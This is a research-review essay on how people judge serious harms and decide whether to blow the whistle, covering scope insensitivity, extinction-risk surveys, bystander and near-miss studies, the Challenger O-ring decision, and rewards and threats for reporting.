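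According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025), people who learned that more than nine million American adults have chest pain each year thought a friend's chest pain was less dangerous and felt less motivated to get the friend urgent medical attention. The researchers attribute this largely to an optimistic assumption that somebody would already have dealt with a widespread problem if it were really serious.

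Part of this reasoning is sensible. If nine million people have chest pain and most of them are alive a year later, chest pain must usually be less deadly than people might fear. Here the number of cases is evidence of how bad each case is, but it isn't when an experimenter states the harm to every victim. Similarly, if the engineer with the boiler test sheet learned that thousands of boilers from other manufacturers had failed the same test, she might conclude that a failure can't mean much, or that the regulator must already know. She could be right, but hundreds of other engineers may have drawn the same conclusion.

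A common problem often has many wrongdoers as well as many victims. After the Volkswagen fraud came out, people wanted to know whether other carmakers had cheated too. Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), in *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, asked 779 people in France to judge a financial adviser who had defrauded his employer and an executive who had evaded tax. In different versions of each case, the wrongdoer had acted alone or was one of two or 30 people who had done the same. The number of wrongdoers did not significantly affect how severely participants judged him or what punishment they recommended. However, about half of the participants gave the highest severity rating, which left little room for differences to appear.

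### Judgments about human extinction

The death of everyone is the extreme case of a harm with many victims. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted for an experiment the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which step is worse, the one from no deaths to 80 per cent or the one from 80 per cent to 100.

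Parfit thought the second step was far worse, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people, but extinction would also remove everyone who might have lived later. He expected most people to disagree. Of 213 British adults who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, only 23 per cent considered the second step the greater one. Schubert and colleagues describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

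Other participants got different versions of the question. One version replaced the people with zebras, and another had people made sterile instead of killed. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, though if most people had died, this would come only after a recovery.

| Version | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
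|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Every difference from the unprompted version was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the long-term future unless someone mentions it. Adding one short paragraph doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which means many of the unprompted answers can't have been firm convictions.

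The majority's answer does not show scope insensitivity. In a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counted every death equally, and counted only deaths, would say that the first step was four times as bad as the second. She would disagree with Parfit about ethics, not arithmetic, because they would differ on whether people who will never be born count as victims. Jones's definition of magnitude does not answer that question.

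The disagreement may also matter little for a decision to report. An observer who believed that her employer was risking the death of 80 per cent of humanity would hardly need to think extinction uniquely bad to consider that serious. But people's answers do seem related to what they choose to work on. Among 28 people who regarded reducing such risks as the most important cause, and who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad unprompted. They may have taken up the cause because they held that view, or picked it up from others who work on the cause.

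Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, extended this research but did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. In one survey, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when Americans in another survey ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. People can sincerely call a vast harm the top priority when they consider it alone and still rank it below familiar problems when they have to choose.

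In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it fell to 9.5 per cent among the half of participants who had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Asking about the city first is a version of unit asking, which Moche (2023), in *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, describes as asking people to help one unit before asking about many.

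That is a large change, but participants were still far from weighing deaths in proportion to their number. A 9.5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 760 million lives, or 760 times the population of the city. The change also did not affect what participants wanted society to do. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue such as health care) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing the risk of extinction), the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance. Coleman and colleagues also taught some people to multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood, but this did not raise the priority they gave to reducing the risk of extinction either. People may accept that a harm is enormous without becoming more willing to prioritise it.

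### Distant victims and close colleagues

Jones expected people to respond more strongly when they feel close to the victims. Climate change research gives this some support. Schubert and colleagues cite work that attributes inaction partly to the problem's temporal and social distance from people. But proximity has the weakest record of the six components in research on ethical decisions. It also overlaps with identifiability. Grolleau and colleagues mention the suggestion that a vivid description works by reducing the social distance between reader and victim, so the photograph in the tainted food experiment may have made the woman seem closer as well as easier to picture.

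A vast harm is hard to place on this scale. If it affects everyone, nearly all of the victims are strangers to the observer, but the observer's children are also among them.

Closeness to the wrongdoer may matter more to someone deciding whether to report. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, pooled 22 experiments on intentions to report, with 4,316 participants. They wanted to explain a puzzling finding from Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's earlier meta-analysis, that people closer to a wrongdoer were more willing to report him. They found that "close" had two meanings, with opposite effects. People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report a friend or someone they liked than someone they were not close to, but 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report a peer than a superior.

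Friendship has about as large an effect as seriousness had in the flour dust experiment by Wise and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different cases and participants. The effect of friendship also varied widely. It was 1.17 standard deviations when students imagined that either a relative or a fellow student was stealing from older people with poor sight, but only 0.12 when a colleague had exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children. The graver harm may have outweighed loyalty in the cancer device experiment, but a colleague is also easier to report than a relative.

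None of these experiments varied the number of victims. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) came closer by varying how salient the damage to the public was when people decided whether to report, but a harm can become more salient without becoming larger. Nobody has yet shown how people weigh a friendship with one wrongdoer against harm to ten, a thousand or ten million strangers they may never meet.

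## Do doubt and delay keep observers silent?

Many observers probably stay silent because they are unsure whether any harm will follow, even when the harm would be terrible. There is less evidence on delay, and some of it is contradictory. In most vignette experiments, researchers state how bad the harm is, so participants have little reason for doubt.

The engineer with the boiler test sheet could have three doubts. She may be unsure whether the manager removed the result, since somebody could have misfiled it. She may know that he removed it but wonder whether that was wrong, because a later test might have replaced it. Or she may be certain that he did wrong but doubt that any boiler will leak.

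Jones's probability of effect covers doubt about whether the act will happen and whether it will cause harm. Doubt about whether the act is wrong is closer to social consensus. Jones was writing about people deciding what to do, whose acts were still in the future, but an observer more often asks whether something has already happened. If the engineer thinks it 80 per cent likely that the manager hid a genuine failure, and that 2 per cent of the boilers will leak if he did, she should expect about 1.6 per cent to leak because of the fault. An investigator could find out whether he hid a genuine failure by asking the laboratory for its records, but the 2 per cent would remain an estimate until many boilers had been in use for years.

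Many whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief, not proof, but weak evidence can still discourage people from reporting. In an experiment on reporting fraud, people were most willing to go to the American financial regulator when they had strong evidence and their company offered a reward for internal reports. When the evidence was weak, the same reward made them less willing to go to the regulator. This experiment dealt with doubt about the act. Dungan and colleagues' measure of "doubts about the act" combined proof, wrongness and seriousness, but left out the chance of harm.

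### Ten certain deaths or a small chance of a million

Suppose an observer knows of two wrongs. One will certainly kill ten people. The other has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people and will otherwise kill nobody, so its expected death toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. By expected harm, the second wrong is 1,000 times as serious as the first, but few people would feel that it was anywhere near that much worse.

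The reason is probably not that 1 per cent sounds small. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used people's choices between gambles to estimate how much weight people give to different probabilities. Their formula gives a 1 per cent chance of a loss a weight of about 4 per cent. If people treated deaths as they treated money in those gambles, and cared about every death equally, the gamble would feel worse than its expected harm.

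But concern grows slowly with the number of deaths, and that can more than cancel the extra weight. A million deaths is 100,000 times as many as ten. If concern grows with the square root of the number, a million deaths feel about 316 times as bad as ten, and a 1 per cent chance of them feels about three times as bad as ten certain deaths. If it grows with the cube root, a million deaths feel only about 46 times as bad, and the 1 per cent chance feels about half as bad as the ten certain deaths. But if people treat that 1 per cent as 4 per cent, it feels about 1.9 times as bad (46 × 0.04). So the ranking depends on how fast concern grows and how much weight people give to a small chance, and nobody has measured either for decisions to report.

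Sometimes people hardly respond to probability at all. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, which is much closer to what the probabilities justify. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this insensitivity "probability neglect" and thinks it happens when an outcome provokes strong feelings. An engineer who keeps picturing a dead family might be as alarmed by a fault in one boiler in 5,000 as by a fault in one in 50.

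Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people may either give too much weight to a very unlikely event or ignore it. One observer could therefore find a vivid but very unlikely danger intolerable while her colleague thinks it not worth mentioning, even if both accept the same estimate of its probability.

An observer who accepts the arithmetic still has a reason to hesitate before warning of the 1 per cent chance. Nothing will happen 99 times out of 100, and her colleagues may then decide that she was an alarmist even though her estimate was accurate. If she warned of the ten certain deaths and nobody listened, the deaths would show that she was right.

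### Smoke, falls and fights

Psychologists have studied uncertain danger most directly in experiments on bystanders. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Seventy-five per cent of those who were alone reported it, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two people who secretly worked for the researchers and ignored the smoke. People who stayed put could see the smoke but tended to explain it as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Their two calm companions apparently strengthened their doubt that it was dangerous.

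People can be much more likely to help when it is clear that someone is hurt. In an experiment that Russell Clark and Larry Word published in 1972, people heard a workman fall in the next room. Everyone went to help when he cried out in pain, whether they were alone or in a group, but far fewer did when they heard only the crash. People also take longer to decide to help when others are present, according to *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior*, and a delay can be fatal if the victim is having a heart attack.

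Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, but the reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise more quickly and clearly that a dangerous emergency is real, which agitates them and moves them to help.

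In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in the magazine The Psychologist, people watched a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of people watching alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those watching with someone else did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. So greater danger made observers more likely to help when they had company, but not when they were alone.

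*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) overstates the meta-analysis in citing it as proof that the bystander effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues found that danger weakened the effect, and that it disappeared only in some situations. The 2025 paper also mentions research using security camera footage from three countries, in which somebody intervened in about nine out of ten public conflicts. That figure counts conflicts in which anyone intervened, so each bystander may still have been unlikely to act. If ten people watch a fight and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of stepping in, somebody will step in 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89).

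The danger in a street fight is easy to see, but a company's most serious problem may be visible only as a few odd numbers in a spreadsheet, and its seriousness doesn't make it any clearer. The two situations differ in other ways too. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when helpers risked physical harm than when they faced other negative consequences, and whistleblowers mostly risk their jobs. But they also found a weaker effect among people who knew each other, as colleagues usually do.

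The presence of other witnesses may also make a wrong seem less serious. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), about 1,560 people in Spain read a scenario in which they were either the only witness to a man abusing his partner or one of several. Lone witnesses rated the abuse as more severe on average (6.53 against 6.34) and felt more responsible (5.45 against 5.14). These differences were small, and the two groups were about equally willing to call the police.

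### When a lucky escape looks like success

Dangerous equipment can show warning signs for years without hurting anyone. If a boiler seal cracks while a family has the windows open, nobody dies, but only by luck. Researchers call this a near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher in both cases than after a failure. People would therefore probably approve of a colleague's reckless decision if it happened to turn out well.

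In later experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. Participants felt safer after a near miss, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of disaster. If this explanation is right, an engineer could keep saying that one seal in 50 will crack while worrying about it less each winter, and a questionnaire item about probability would not measure the change.

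It can be reasonable to feel safer when nothing bad happens, but a near miss can be evidence of greater danger. Suppose a design is equally likely to be good or bad. A good design causes a disaster in 1 per cent of uses and shows damage without a disaster in another 5 per cent. For a bad one, the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. Before anyone uses the design, the chance of a disaster is 10.5 per cent. After one use with no damage, it falls to about 7 per cent. After one use with damage but no disaster, it rises to about 18 per cent. Someone who counts the use with damage as a success therefore lowers her estimate of the risk when she should raise it.

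Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the way a near miss is described affects how much risk people take afterward. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

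Organisations can learn to see near misses the second way, within limits. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airline data from 1990 to 2007, and Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that airlines learned from near misses of a recognised type that had already caused accidents. They may not have learned from events that fitted no category or seemed to belong to a harmless one. Madsen also studied two decades of unmanned NASA missions. According to the trade magazine Design World, NASA recognised near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

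Those studies concern risky choices and learning, but hospital studies have looked at reporting itself. In a survey of 349 nurses in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33 per cent correctly identified a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. Staff interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report* gave practical reasons for not reporting. A nurse who picks up the wrong bag of fluid and puts it back has harmed nobody, and one nurse said that reporting every such slip would overwhelm them with paperwork. These are mostly routine reports about honest mistakes, which differ greatly from reports that expose a manager. But if staff often skip a form when luck or quick thinking has prevented harm, they would presumably also hold back from reports that put them at more risk.

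The near misses that come closest to harming a patient are the most worth knowing about, but staff may not report them if they are afraid to speak up. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs vulnerability* (2021) summarises a study of cancer radiotherapy by Jung and colleagues. They found that psychological safety, the shared belief that it is safe to speak up, affected reporting more strongly when a near miss had come closer to causing harm.

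### Harm that comes years later

A delay before the harm can change how much people care about it, how likely they think it is and how much time they have to prevent it. This mix of effects may help explain why Kusyk and Schwartz found only a moderate link for temporal immediacy.

People seem to value future lives less when they choose between public programmes. In surveys that Maureen Cropper and colleagues published in 1994, the typical respondent considered saving six people in 25 years equivalent to saving one now. That implies a discount of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a death from a boiler that leaks after 15 years would count about a third as much as a death today. Some respondents explained that society would find other ways to save people by then, which reflects doubt that the harm would happen rather than less concern for later deaths. Shane Frederick later showed that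 the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

Moral psychologists have found some evidence of the opposite. In 2008 Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that people made more extreme moral judgments of distant behaviour than of near behaviour. They explained this with construal level theory, according to which people think about distant things more abstractly and so pay more attention to principles. Other researchers found that people condemned questionable conduct more harshly when it lay in the distant future.

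These findings are disputed. In four experiments reported in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) found that concrete thinking led to more extreme judgments than abstract thinking did. Mårtensson reviewed the research in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* and concluded that most studies link abstract thinking to stronger judgments, but that the results are inconsistent.

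Even if these findings were consistent, we would learn little from them about Jones's temporal immediacy, the time between an act and its consequences. Judging a bribe that somebody will pay in 20 years is different from judging somebody who hides a test result today and thereby causes a family's death in 20 years. Gong and Medin prompted people to think abstractly or concretely, without delaying either the act or its consequences.

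Abstract thinking may also affect reporting when loyalties conflict. *Conflicting Loyalties* describes three studies, with 929 participants in total, of people torn between loyalty to a colleague and loyalty to society. When loyalty was on their minds, thinking abstractly affected whether they would blow the whistle, and it encouraged people who value loyalty to do so. Distance from a harm therefore need not keep an observer silent if it also gives her some distance from a colleague she is loyal to.

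People also have to think of a delayed harm before it can worry them. In *Looking around and looking ahead*, Fichtel, Gujar and colleagues (2022) asked participants to forecast either a few or many outcomes of their actions before choosing a plan. Social consensus seemed to do little to make the plans more ethical when the consequences were small or participants had forecast only a few outcomes. The experiment varied neither the delay nor the chance of harm, but people whose deadline leaves no time for forecasting would probably overlook a distant harm more readily than a near one.

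When harm is delayed, an observer has more time to prevent it. If the seal takes 15 years to crack, a report this month could prevent every death, whereas a report about a boiler that is leaking now may come too late for some households. But a long delay also means that keeping quiet on any particular day never clearly leads to a death. The engineer can wait for another test, a new manager or a braver colleague, and each wait will look reasonable.

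### The night before the Challenger launch

The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had the opposite problem, because they had less than a day to make their case. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, had warned the evening before that it was too cold to fly. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas.

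The argument was about probability, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later heard detailed testimony about it. The magnitude of consequences was not in dispute, because NASA had classified the seal since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew.

On a conference call with NASA that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described jet-black grease between the seals after the 53°F flight, a sign that hot gas had got past the first O-ring. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder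 flight had leaked much more.

NASA's George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints and that the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "put on his management hat", and Lund dropped his opposition. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

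Lund testified that the engineers had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, when they normally had to prove that it would work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, said they could not have proved it, because five of the seals did not fail even on that flight. In a 1989 statistical analysis, Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with 2 per cent at 60°F. By that estimate, launching in the cold was extremely reckless, but about seven such launches in eight would have avoided catastrophe, and Boisjoly would have looked wrong.

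The engineers could have made a better case from data they already had. All four flights with joints below 65°F had shown signs of O-ring trouble, compared with three of the 20 or so warmer ones. On the call, people compared two flights that had both leaked, one cold and one warm, but left out the many warm flights with no leak, which made temperature look unimportant.

The earlier leaks were near misses, and familiarity seems to have made them less alarming. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Six times in a row, Mulloy had waived a launch restriction imposed because of the seals. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with launches under normal conditions.

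There was also doubt about whether the decision was the kind of wrong that whistleblowers report. Boisjoly strongly disagreed with it, but he testified that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. He thought he had lost an argument rather than witnessed misconduct, which may explain why he stopped objecting just as well as the uncertainty does.

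His colleague Allan McDonald, who was at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers during the break and told them he would not want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about any of this. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, had heard at about 7 p.m., before the main call, that some Thiokol staff were worried about the seals in the cold. When he asked about it at 5 a.m., Mulloy and another manager told him the matter was settled. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Silence at the end of the call had made strong opposition look like agreement, much as calm faces did in the smoky room.

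The disclosures that made these engineers known as whistleblowers came after the accident. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the Presidential Commission to the call. He, Boisjoly and Thompson testified about it to the Commission on 14 and 25 February. By then seven people were dead and an official inquiry was investigating the cause, so the engineers no longer had to persuade anyone that the danger was real. Their testimony took courage, but it does not show that people will report a harm that may never happen. Before the launch, when the harm was still uncertain, they had warned their managers and their customer, but they do not appear to have warned anyone else.

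## Can seriousness outweigh the personal cost of reporting?

Someone who is certain that a wrong is serious may still not report it for fear of the consequences to herself. Oelrich notes that whistleblowers can lose their jobs, suffer retaliation from colleagues and superiors, or face prosecution. People say they would report serious wrongs more readily than minor ones, even when they could suffer for it, so seriousness can probably outweigh some personal risk. There is much less evidence that a wrong can be so serious that the risk stops mattering.

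### Trade-off or duty

On the trade-off account, people weigh the seriousness of wrongdoing against the harm they might suffer for reporting it. A deadlier leak makes the engineer with the boiler test sheet more willing to report, a greater risk of dismissal makes her less willing, and a large enough change in either can offset the other. *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010) supports this account with data from 159 experienced IT project managers. Most of the influences it tested seemed to work at least partly by changing how far the managers thought the benefits of reporting outweighed the drawbacks. But people can also make this comparison afterwards, to justify an answer they have already given.

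On the duty account, the engineer weighs the personal consequences of reporting only while the wrong is fairly minor. Once it is serious enough, she feels she has to report it and no longer considers what will happen to her.

The two accounts disagree most about wrongs that are both grave and dangerous to report. If people weigh seriousness against the danger to themselves, some will report such a wrong, but fewer will as the danger increases. If they feel a duty to report it, nearly everyone who sees how grave it is will do so, and extra danger will make little difference. The duty account therefore predicts an interaction, in which danger deters people less from reporting grave wrongs than minor ones.

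An interaction does not prove the duty account, however. Suppose a threat of dismissal cuts the odds of reporting to a third of what they were. The share of observers who report would fall from 5 to about 2 per cent for a trivial wrong, from 50 to 25 per cent for a moderate one, and from 95 to about 86 per cent for a grave one. The threat seems to matter most for the moderate wrong, although it cuts the odds by the same factor in all three cases. A researcher who compared only the moderate and grave wrongs might conclude that people stop caring about the threat when the wrong is grave.

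### Money and the seriousness of a fraud

Researchers often study rewards instead of threats, because a reward can offset some of what a whistleblower stands to lose. In a 2018 study described in UNSW Business School's *Why come forward with information on a fraud?*, Paul Andon, Clinton Free and colleagues asked roughly 80 professional accountants whether they would report a fraud. Free says people who thought the fraud was very serious would report it "almost regardless" of whether there was a reward. Those who thought it was less serious were more willing to report it if they would be paid.

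This looks like a sense of duty, but people who are already near the top of the scale for willingness to report cannot become much more willing when offered money. The study also did not test whether a threat would deter the people who thought the fraud very serious. An accountant who would report it without a reward might still keep quiet if reporting it would end her career.

Pulungan, Afriani and Hasudungan (2020), in *Apakah insentif keuangan dan persepsi keseriusan berpengaruh terhadap keputusan aparatur sipil negara*, found a similar interaction among 107 Indonesian civil servants. Participants imagined discovering that a head of department had misused 5 billion rupiah through invoices from a fictitious supplier. Some read that they would get no reward for reporting him, and others that they could get up to 10 million rupiah, or 0.2 per cent of the loss. Average willingness to go to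 an outside body such as the police was almost the same in the two groups, at 3.59 and 3.63 out of 5. Willingness correlated at 0.50 with how serious participants thought the corruption was.

The reward seemed to encourage reporting only when people thought the corruption less serious (p = 0.002 for the interaction). But 91 of the 107 participants rated its seriousness 4 or 5 out of 5. Only 16 gave lower ratings, and they were divided between the two versions, which is too few to show how a reward affects the reporting of minor wrongs. Everyone also read about the same corruption, so the ratings may reflect differences between the participants more than an effect of seriousness.

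People may also play down how much money would influence them. *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* (Feldman, 2011) describes *The incentives matrix* (2010), a survey of more than 2,000 employees by Feldman and Orly Lobel. The employees predicted that they would report more readily than their colleagues, and their colleagues more readily than most people. They also thought a large reward would motivate other people much more than a duty to report would. The survey found that offering a reward sometimes reduced reporting.

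Butler and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using real money. In their laboratory experiment, 206 participants played employees whose manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which would cost six members of the public $1 each. Employees decided in advance whether they would report him if he did. Reporting cost them $2.50, but some could also receive a $5 reward. The researchers varied whether members of the public knew about their losses and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

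| What the public knew and could do | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know of its losses, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Knew of its losses, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Did not know of its losses, could respond | 9% | 40% |
| Knew of its losses, could respond | 18% | 57% |

When the public could not respond, a reward affected reporting only if the harm was hidden from the public. That resembles the result for accountants, but under the duty account most employees should have reported the visible harm without a reward, and only 23 per cent did. When the public could respond, a reward roughly tripled reporting of the visible harm. The harm was the same size throughout and very small, so the experiment provides little evidence about grave wrongs. It does show that a reward can have no effect because few people will report with or without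 one.

In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that money affected reporting, and that fines for staying silent had the largest effect. A simple command to report also increased reporting, which suggests that people respond to duty as well as to cost. However, this duty came from an instruction and did not depend on how serious the wrong was.

Butler and colleagues cite evidence from large American companies that rewards also matter for major frauds. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in industries where they could claim a reward under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, and a fraud against investors may not seem serious to an accountant. Even so, the gap suggests that some people still consider their own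 interests when a wrong is large.

Rewards can also change how people think about reporting. In an experiment described by Florida Atlantic University, auditors and accountants thought prompt reporting was less likely when a reward existed but the fraud was too small to qualify for it. Wainberg, one of the researchers, thinks the money displaced their moral reasoning. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin describes a field experiment at the Afghan education ministry, where rewards could reduce reporting when employees knew that their absent colleagues might be punished. He attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. Studies of rewards are therefore an imperfect way to learn how personal cost affects reporting, since taking the money can itself seem morally wrong.

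### Threats and protection

Masser and Brown (1996), in *When Would You Do It?*, tested the effect of threats more directly by asking 48 white-collar workers about cases that varied in the seriousness of the malpractice, the threat of retaliation against the observer and the observer's occupational status. People were more willing to report malpractice when it was serious, and when the threat was low. But the threat made a significant difference only for serious white-collar malpractice.

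This result is nearly the opposite of what the duty account predicts. It fits a trade-off if few people would have reported the minor malpractice anyway, because the threat would then have had few reports to deter. But the study was very small for testing how three influences combine, so it may have missed an effect of the threat in the other cases.

Personal cost can matter even when seriousness seems not to. In Kaplan and Whitecotton's *An examination of auditors' reporting intentions* (2001), auditors were more willing to report a colleague over a client's job offer when they expected a lower personal cost or felt more responsible for reporting. Their ratings of seriousness had no significant link with their willingness to report. This is consistent with both accounts, because the colleague had only broken a professional rule, which may have been too mild a breach to create a duty. People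 can also feel responsible because of their job, regardless of how serious the wrong is.

Khan, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, surveyed 354 telecom employees in Pakistan three times, a month apart. They concluded that seriousness made people more willing to report internally and that the threat of retaliation made them less willing. They also studied rationalisation, meaning the reasoning people use to persuade themselves to report, for instance that the law will protect them. Willingness rose less steeply with seriousness among people who rationalised more (a slope of 0.79, compared with 1.27 among those who rationalised less).

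These results have several problems. The seriousness scale asked whether employees had seen any of 14 kinds of wrongdoing in the past year, which is a better measure of what they had come across than of how serious it was. When Khan and colleagues split the results by rationalisation, greater threats were associated with more willingness to report, which contradicts their conclusion. They also did not test whether a threat matters less when a wrong is more serious.

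Anticipated regret, which is how bad people expect to feel later if they say nothing, is a useful idea here because silence can also hurt the person who stays silent. The regret people expect probably grows with the seriousness of the wrong. An engineer who expects to be haunted by a family's death might report a leak despite a serious threat to her job. She would seem to be ignoring the risk to herself, but she would have compared it with the regret she expected and chosen what she thought would hurt her less.

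Protection should make the decision to report easier by reducing the personal risk. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) examined both protection and seriousness, using answers from about 13,000 US federal employees and 132 Indonesian government employees. In the American data, willingness to report correlated about as strongly with believing that one's organisation protects whistleblowers (0.20) as with the importance people gave to seriousness.

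But they measured seriousness by asking how important a danger to life or a serious cost to the government would be in encouraging someone to report, not by asking about a particular wrong. The average rating for danger to life was 4.88 out of 5, so the answers could hardly distinguish people who would report from people who would not. Latan and colleagues tested the separate effects of protection and seriousness, but not whether protection matters less when a wrong is more serious.

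Ningsih, Arifuddin and Usman (2024), in *Impact of organizational commitment and perceived seriousness on whistleblowing intention*, tested whether legal protection changes the link between seriousness and willingness to report among Indonesian auditors. They found no significant change (p = 0.85). If auditors felt a duty to report grave wrongs whatever the risk, protection should have mattered mainly for lesser ones. The result therefore fits a simple trade-off between seriousness and risk better, but detecting an interaction usually takes far more participants than detecting a separate effect of the same size.

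### An illustration with a threshold

Invented numbers can show how a trade-off might work. Suppose an observer's felt seriousness is the base-10 logarithm of the number of expected deaths, so each tenfold increase adds one point. This reflects the evidence that concern grows slowly with numbers. The personal cost sets a threshold of 3, and she reports if felt seriousness is above it.

| What the observer expects | Expected deaths | Felt seriousness | Decision |
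|---|---|---|---|
| Ten certain deaths | 10 | 1 | Silence |
| 10,000 certain deaths | 10,000 | 4 | Report |
| A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 100 | 2 | Silence |

If an anonymous hotline lowers the threshold to 1.5, she will also report the 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths, but not the ten certain deaths. If the risk of prosecution raises it to 5, she will stay silent even about 10,000 certain deaths. The duty account would add a second threshold, say at 3.5, above which she reports whatever the consequences for her. She would then report the 10,000 certain deaths even if the first threshold were 5.

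The shape of the curve relating expected deaths to felt seriousness matters most when the personal cost of reporting changes. Imagine three observers who would each report anything worse than 1,000 expected deaths, until a rise in personal cost doubles the felt seriousness they require. If an observer's felt seriousness rises in proportion to deaths, they will now report only above 2,000 expected deaths. If it rises with the square root, they will report only above 4,000, and if it rises with the logarithm, only above a million. When concern grows very slowly, even a moderate increase in personal cost can outweigh an enormous increase in harm. If concern levels off below the required level, the observer won't report, however many deaths they expect.

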